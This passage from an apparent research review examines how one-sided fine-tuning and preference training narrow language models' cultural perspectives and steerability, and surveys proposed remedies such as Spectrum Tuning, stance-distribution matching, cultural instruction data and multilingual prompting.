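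A model can also sometimes be steered toward a view without recognizing it, at least as this test measures recognition. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%. So on at least 12% of questions, it gave the right answers under instruction but failed to match those answers to the views when asked directly.

### Erased or hard to reach

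To test the connection, the researchers further trained the final fine-tuned Llama models on recognition questions only. Each prompt contained a principle and two answers, and the model had to choose the answer that fitted the principle better. The training covered both sides of the dimension and included no instructions to adopt a view. It used the same questions as before, so the models still had not seen the test questions.

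| Measure | Before one-sided training | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

Most of the recovery took only a few updates. It extended to the unseen subjects and to written responses, where the average rating under instruction rose to 6.63, higher than before any training. The default mostly stayed in place, but the trained side's share fell to 35% in the run toward short-term orientation and to 74% in the run toward competitive achievement.

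Such a quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had made the opposing view hard to access rather than erased it. But recognition tuning shows the model which answers belong to the opposing side, so it could have retaught that knowledge instead of restoring access to it. The models also ended up more steerable than they were originally, which indicates that they learned something beyond what they had lost. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the improvement may partly be transfer between two similar tasks. They do not claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability.

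An experiment on mathematical reasoning included a control that is missing here. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained a model repeatedly on the same few hundred worked solutions, then briefly on unrelated instructions at a high learning rate. Its accuracy dropped from 95% to 59%. Five updates on new mathematics problems restored almost all of the lost accuracy, but so did twenty updates on general chat responses that showed the format of reasoning and contained almost no mathematics. Those responses could hardly have retaught the subject, so the recovery is good evidence that the ability had survived. An equivalent control for cultural values would train the models to match answers to unrelated principles, such as "choose the cheaper option", and test whether they could again argue for equal standing.

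How long the training lasts may matter too. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught small models an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them in a prompt, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. If cultural perspectives work the same way, a model could first stop offering a view, then become hard to steer toward it, and lose the underlying knowledge much later. The delayed decline in written steerability would fit that sequence, but Dierking and colleagues did not examine the models' internal representations.

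### American survey questions

CDEval's answers express abstract values, and no one has checked them against the people who supposedly hold those values. The researchers therefore repeated the fine-tuning experiment with questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They kept questions on which two groups had opposing majorities of more than 65% each, leaving 719 political questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans and 97 religious questions that divide atheists from Protestants.

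| Topic and measure | Start | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Politics: steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Religion: recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| Religion: steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

One-sided training again reduced steerability, but by far less than on CDEval, partly because the model was much less steerable to begin with. It already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions. The religious results rest on only 50 test questions, so each question changes them by two points.

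Here recognition rose while steerability fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lose steerability because they can no longer recognize the right answer. Recognition tuning still helped, and it left the default at about 90%. But it raised both recognition and steerability far above their starting levels, so on these questions it must have taught the model something new about the groups or the task, not only restored a lost ability.

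### How this differs from ordinary post-training

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided, and they say the setup is not meant to represent commercial models. A commercial developer's training data cover thousands of subjects and seldom favor one side of a cultural disagreement consistently.

With more ordinary data, the two training stages appear to differ in how much they change a model's stances. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on contested topics during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning set those stances early. On immigration, fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations raised one model's share of neutral responses by 38 points. Preference training on two popular datasets generally changed the stances less, though in one case it moved support for action on climate change by 27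 points. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets mostly differed in style rather than stance. When the researchers instead built pairs that took opposite stances, preference training with DPO increased one model's support for immigration by 53 points.

The preference data in the CDEval experiment resemble those artificial pairs, so its DPO and RLHF results probably exaggerate what ordinary preference training does to cultural values. The fine-tuning results may be closer to practice, because ordinary instruction data can unintentionally favor one side. Bhatia and colleagues classified 67% of the relevant responses in Alpaca, a widely used set of model-written examples, as supportive of their topic. They did not test whether the models could still argue for the other side when asked.

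*CapTrack* (2026) looked for lost abilities more broadly, in models of up to 80 billion parameters. It also found that instruction tuning changed models the most, while preference training changed them less and could partly restore lost abilities. Borah and colleagues blame instruction tuning, and these findings agree with that view more closely than the results on follow-up questions in *Grounding Gaps* do.

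A trained habit can also persist despite instructions when no cultural value is involved. Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, fine-tuned small models on the same requests with different styles of response. When the models were told to cover only what the user had asked, answers from one trained to avoid saying too little averaged 40 Chinese characters, compared with 22 from one trained to answer proportionately. The study used only 240 training examples per style, but it suggests that ordinary training for helpfulness could cause a mild loss of steerability.

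Each setting in the CDEval experiment also had only one training run, so the results don't show how much a different random ordering of the data would change them. The overall decline is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was consistent across twelve runs and three models. Chance is a more plausible explanation for small irregularities, such as the dip in the RLHF default to 86% at $\beta = 500$.

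The results show that one-sided training can weaken a model's ability to answer from another perspective. The researchers never had the trained models write questions, so they didn't test whether this training also makes a model's questions more inward-looking.

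## Attempts to restore varied questions and perspectives

If further instruction tuning on different data improves the questions a model asks, instruction tuning itself can't be the cause of the earlier weakness. The cause could still be the examples developers originally used for tuning, or it could be pretraining, because later training can make up for weaknesses that began there. Most attempted remedies address the answers models give rather than the questions they ask, though the fine-tuning experiments in CUEST are an exception.

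### Training Llama on people's questions

Borah and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B assistant to ask questions more like those of people in Brazil, the UK and the Philippines. They presented the training questions in two ways. In the first, the prompt asked the model to write a question that someone from the country might ask, and the response was a real question. In the second, the prompt was a remark invented by GPT-4o that could lead up to the real question, and the response was again that question. For example, one user had asked which book "the spag yeti" was in, so GPT-4o wrote a remark about reading quirky children's books to a daughter. Both formats train the model directly to produce the question, because the question is the response.

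The questions came from Yahoo! Answers, from three Reddit forums (r/brazil, r/askuk and r/philippines), or from both. Yahoo had too few questions, so the researchers swapped words and substituted synonyms until they had 1,000 examples per country. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with adapters, which add a small number of new parameters and train only those. They trained on each country separately and on all three together, for a total of 24 versions.

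Fine-tuning closed up to half the gap in style between the model's questions and people's. The effect varied considerably with the training data, and Reddit questions worked better than Yahoo questions. This is surprising because the researchers compared the results with Yahoo questions, but the swapped words may have spoiled the Yahoo examples. Adapters also worked better than full fine-tuning, and lead-in remarks worked better than plain instructions.

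The results for topic preferences were much worse. Only two of the 24 versions matched people's topic rankings better than the original model did with a persona prompt, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.32 compared with 0.26. Seventeen versions had negative correlations, and the average was −0.10.

Picking the best of 24 versions also overstates how well the method works. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the highest of 24 random draws from such a spread would be about 0.34. Pure luck is less likely because the two successful versions both used adapters, lead-in remarks, Reddit data and all three countries. But Brazil, the UK and the Philippines are among the nine countries whose human topic lists are suspiciously alphabetical, so a model that matches those lists better may not have learned anything about what people there find interesting.

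### Asking without being told to

The researchers then tested whether the models would ask questions in conversation. They wrote 40 everyday remarks, such as "Maria refused to shake hands at the event," and 30 about customs in the three countries. In the prompt, they told each model that it was a curious agent concerned with cultural awareness, but did not tell it to ask questions. Two people judged whether each reply contained a real request for information.

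The adapter model produced a question in 75% of cases, the fully fine-tuned model in 20%, and the original model in none. When given a remark about the social rituals of Brazilian football, the adapter model produced a question about which traditions were popular. The other two models' replies expressed interest, followed by statements.

With 70 remarks per model, a gap between 75% and 20% is far too large to be chance, but the adapters may not be the cause. The researchers chose the best version of each type, and the adapter model was trained only on Reddit questions, while the fully fine-tuned model was trained on both Reddit and Yahoo questions. The altered Yahoo questions could be part of the reason the fully fine-tuned model asked so few questions.

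The test also closely resembles the training. Both models had practiced replying to a remark with a question, so the adapter model's 75% shows mainly that it learned what it was taught. Still, supervised fine-tuning on examples that respond with a question made an assistant ask far more questions, as it did when Tan and colleagues trained models on teachers' comments. A shortage of such examples in ordinary instruction data is therefore a more plausible cause than the training method.

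It is unknown whether the questions became more outward-looking, because the researchers did not count the outward-looking ones. In one encouraging result, the adapter model asked questions in response to 29 of the 30 cultural remarks when the country was removed, compared with 27 when it was named. For example, when a remark said that hospitality takes unusual forms in the Philippines, the model talked about Filipino ideas of family and asked nothing. With the country removed, it asked what was unique about hospitality in the other person's culture.

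### Whether the questions improve the answers

Borah and colleagues argue that curiosity also helps a model understand other cultures. They tested this in four conditions. In the first, the original Llama-3-8B answered cultural questions directly. In the second, it first wrote and answered one or two questions of its own. In the third, the adapter model wrote the questions, and the original model answered them and made the final choice. In the fourth, they trained adapters on follow-up questions GPT-4o had written for the benchmark items. Besides NormAd and CulturalBench, they used *Cultural Commonsense*, in which a model fills in a blank in a sentence about a country's customs.

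| Method | NormAd | CulturalBench | Cultural Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.48% | 64.71% | 48.48% |
| Original model writes the questions | 72.09% | 67.64% | 49.64% |
| Reddit-trained model writes the questions | 71.06% | 68.21% | 56.16% |
| Model trained on GPT-4o's questions writes them | 78.8% | 68.1% | 57.16% |

Every form of questioning worked better than answering directly, but training the questioner on Reddit did not reliably improve accuracy further. When the Reddit-trained model replaced the prompted one, accuracy fell from 72.09% to 71.06% on NormAd and rose by about half a percentage point on CulturalBench, or seven of the 1,227 questions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

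The 6.5-point gain on Cultural Commonsense is larger, but the published example offers only two options, "rare" and "common." If the other items are similar, the model started at chance and ended slightly above it. The 78.8% on NormAd is the most impressive figure but the hardest to interpret, because GPT-4o's questions may have hinted at the right answers.

A simpler explanation for all of these gains is that writing questions and answers gives the model more text to work with before it decides, and models often do better when they can reason in writing first. The researchers could have controlled for this by having the model write two ordinary observations instead.

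The models' questions make it less clear that fine-tuning broadened the model's curiosity. The Reddit-trained model mostly asked yes-or-no questions about whether something was rude or acceptable, while the prompted model asked more open-ended questions and mentioned the country more often. Yes-or-no questions may well be better for choosing between two labels, but they are not what one would want from a model meant to be more curious.

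### Training on many possible answers

Other researchers have changed the training data more fundamentally, so that models learn from many people's answers to the same kind of question. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, ratings, poems and random draws. Each training sequence describes a task, then lists inputs and outputs, often from one person. For example, the inputs might be the questions in a values survey and the outputs one person's answers.

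If $z$ is the description and $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the $j$th input and output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j).$$

The method applies the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss to several outputs in a row. At the first output, the model has only the description, so it minimizes the loss by spreading its probability over everything people might plausibly say. At later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to infer what this particular person is like. The method thus trains for variety and for a kind of steerability in which the model adapts to examples rather than to a named country.

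The researchers first compared released assistants with their base versions on these tasks. The assistants were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven, two of which involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer. On tests of general knowledge and ability, the assistants used examples about as well as base models or better. They seem to have trouble only when the examples should override what they would otherwise predict. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, but the assistants had also received preference training.

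Overconfidence accounts for much of the damage from instruction tuning. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma-3-12B was right 42.1% of the time as a base model and 40.4% as an assistant. But the assistant gave so little probability to answers other than its best guess that the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the probability typically given to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%.

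One task comes close to measuring question writing. The models had to predict messages that real people had sent to chatbots, after seeing a few others. A lower loss is better:

| Model | Base | Released assistant | Base after Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.4 | 117 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.2 | 97.8 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | 77.6 | 72.0 |

All three assistants were worse than their base models at predicting what people would write. Naous and colleagues found the opposite for Llama-3-8B when they gave the models no description of what the user wanted. The examples in the prompt probably explain the difference, since they show a base model what kind of text should come next. Spectrum Tuning barely worsened the predictions, so fine-tuning a base model doesn't have to weaken its grasp of how people ask. The loss measures only how well the models predicted people's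 messages, so it can't show whether the assistants' own questions would have been more inward-looking.

### Data, loss or starting point

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained versions with one thing changed. The figures below are averages over the three model families. The first column is a model's loss on multiple-choice tasks when given examples, relative to Spectrum Tuning. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the real spread of answers, which is zero for a perfect match. The third is the number of different valid outputs the model produces in 100 attempts when given only a description.

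| Version | Relative loss | Divergence | Different valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Released assistant | 2.62 | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Same data, loss on the first output only | 1.03 | 0.067 | 37.9 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the assistant | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 |
| Small sample of the same data | 1.03 | 0.086 | 21.8 |
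| Equally small sample of single-answer tasks | 1.03 | 0.111 | 12.7 |

The fourth row is essentially ordinary instruction tuning on unusually varied data, and it did nearly as well as the full method. In the last two rows, which hold the amount of data constant, training on tasks with one right answer produced a worse match to the spread of answers and fewer different outputs than training on tasks with many. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of released models because the researchers controlled the training. They suggest that a model narrows largely because of the kind of examples it learns from.

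The version that started from an assistant recovered nearly all of the variety and steerability, which would be difficult if post-training had erased what the model knew about how people differ. Starting from base weights still worked slightly better, as it did for Naous and colleagues' simulated users.

A developer could not simply replace an assistant's post-training with Spectrum Tuning. On general tests, the tuned models did about as well as base models and worse than assistants. In a human evaluation using Gemma, they gave more distinct usable responses than the assistant did, but they often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. On one of the two sets of prompts, they were no better than a base model that had seen a few examples.

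### Setting a target for each perspective

Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy for the one-sided default, which their recognition tuning had left mostly in place. *Stance-distribution matching* lets the developer decide how often each perspective should appear. It adds a third term to the usual objective for preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\pi} \,\|\, q).$$

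Here $p^{\pi}$ is the share of the model's responses that express each perspective, and $q$ is the developer's target. A smaller $\eta$ holds the model closer to the target. If $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the mix of perspectives that ordinary preference training would produce, the best mix under the new objective is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \eta}.$$

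In the earlier example about caring for an aging parent, where 60% of responses stressed personal choice at the start, a target of 50% for each side would give these shares for personal choice:

| $\beta$ | Ordinary preference training | With $\eta = 10$ | With $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 77% | 55% |
| 50 | 99.997% | 85% | 55% |
| No limit | 100% | 88% | 55% |

Family duty no longer disappears, no matter how weak the original penalty becomes. But the correction changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, responses keep the proportions that ordinary preference training gives them, so every response in favor of family duty could still make the same stock argument.

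The researchers had the judging model from their earlier experiments rate each response, then compared the ratings with the target. They pooled the ratings over all relevant questions because estimating the mix for each question would take too many samples. A model can therefore meet the target while being completely one-sided on every question, as long as it takes different sides on different questions.

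Two reported runs started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The first rewarded competitive achievement and set a target for attitudes to authority. The rewarded side's share of the default rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The second rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism. The rewarded side's share rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

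So a developer can apparently push a model hard on one value and still widen its range on another. But the same judge supplied the training signal and measured the outcome, and the researchers did not compare these runs with identical runs without the target. The target also excluded neutral answers. Much of the second run's improvement came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%, which made the model more opinionated rather than more balanced on each question.

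The researchers did not test steerability after this training, and they warn that the method doesn't guarantee it. They also did not have the models write questions. The objective would suit question writing well, since a developer could treat inward- and outward-looking questions as the two perspectives and set a target for each.

### Instruction data about other cultures

A more direct approach is to teach models about the cultures they know least. In *CultureInstruct*, Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) built 430,000 English instructions from web documents about subjects such as religion, history, food and social norms in 183 countries. They used a model to turn the documents into question-and-answer pairs, summaries, sentence completions and similar exercises. They then fine-tuned several existing assistants on this material and some other cultural datasets.

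Scores on cultural knowledge rose for every model, which shows that instruction tuning can add to what a model knows about other cultures. On CulturalBench, Qwen2-7B improved from 47.6% to 67.5% and Llama-3.1-8B from 48.8% to 59.5%. On a test of etiquette, Llama's score rose from 59.5 to 73.0 for the Middle East but fell from 85.4 to 83.4 for America and Europe, where it had initially scored highest.

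The effect on the models' views is less clear. After the training, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to international opinion surveys were closer to those of people in the US, Japan, Germany and China, the only four countries for which the researchers published results. The model may have learned how each population thinks, or it may only have become less certain, which brings its answers closer to people's whenever opinion is divided.

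Pham and colleagues did not examine the questions their models ask, and the data give little reason to expect better questions, since most of the exercises train a model to extract or supply facts. Learning more about Vietnamese noodle soups could help a model ask more informed questions about them, but it could also make it less likely to ask any.

### Local-language data and a base-model comparison

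General instruction data in a local language may help too, even without cultural content. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell which stereotypes people in the US, the Netherlands and China would recognize. Every one of the 728 statements in their dataset is a stereotype in at least one country, so a model must adjust its answer to the country it is asked about. The assistants tended to call every statement a stereotype, whichever country they were told to imagine themselves in.

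Further instruction tuning usually helped. Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.208 to 0.310 in the Dutch setting after training on Dutch instructions unrelated to stereotypes. Results did not improve steadily with more data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.371 in Dutch before training, 0.355 after 10,000 examples, 0.391 after 200,000 and 0.381 after 400,000.

These gains may have little to do with culture. Llama improved far more in the American setting, from 0.272 to 0.401, after training on English chat data, although it had presumably already seen plenty of English and American material. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that the new training partly undid earlier safety training. That safety training may have made the assistants too quick to treat any offensive statement as a stereotype.

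Results from the same tuning on base models offer some support for blaming instruction tuning. In the American setting, the Llama base model started with a score of 0.406, well above the assistant's. Training on the same English chat data lowered it to 0.284. Of the seven instruction datasets, six made the Llama base model worse, while five improved the assistant.

The same examples can harm a base model and help an assistant. Because the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, preference training cannot explain the base model's decline. But in the Dutch and Chinese settings, the base models did worse than the assistants from the start, the opposite of what we would expect if post-training generally weakened a model's grasp of foreign cultures. Recognizing stereotypes is also only a small part of perspective-taking, and the models again generated no questions.

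### Combining answers from several languages

The easiest remedies leave the model unchanged. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question in English, Chinese and Japanese, translated the responses into English and combined them. Each prompt also told the model that it was an assistant who spoke the language, and some versions added a name, a birthplace and a favorite food.

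They tried this on statements about social norms that divide people, such as whether it is wrong to keep your health a secret. Human agreement with these statements ranged from 25% to 75%. The researchers gave each model three prompts per statement and measured the entropy of its verdicts. The figures are for agreement or disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Three English prompts | Three random personas in English | Three languages with added cultural details |
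|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.076 | 0.150 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.190 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.048 | 0.122 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.469 |

A model's three verdicts either all agree or split two to one. GPT-4o's figure of 0.247 therefore means its verdicts split on about a quarter of the statements, up from fewer than one in ten with English prompts. Three people chosen at random would split on 56% to 75% of them. The method helps, but for three of the four models, the verdicts still agreed far more often than different people's do. Llama-3.1-8B came closest to the human range, though some of its disagreement may reflect its weaker Chinese and Japanese.

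The prompt's language mattered most when the prompt contained few other cultural details. Responses were also more accurate in Chinese. When the researchers asked for people in various professions, 92 of 105 Chinese names were real examples if the prompt was in Chinese, compared with 77 if it was in English. Tests that use an English persona prompt, like the one in CUEST, may therefore underestimate a model's knowledge of a country.

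The method's success shows that these assistants could still express views missing from their default English answers. The method does not change those defaults, so a user who asks once in English will still see the same narrow range. Wang and colleagues did not apply it to question writing, where more variety might not be enough. Prompts in three languages could produce questions about family life in Britain, China and Japan, and the combined list would look international even if each supposed asker asked only about their own country.
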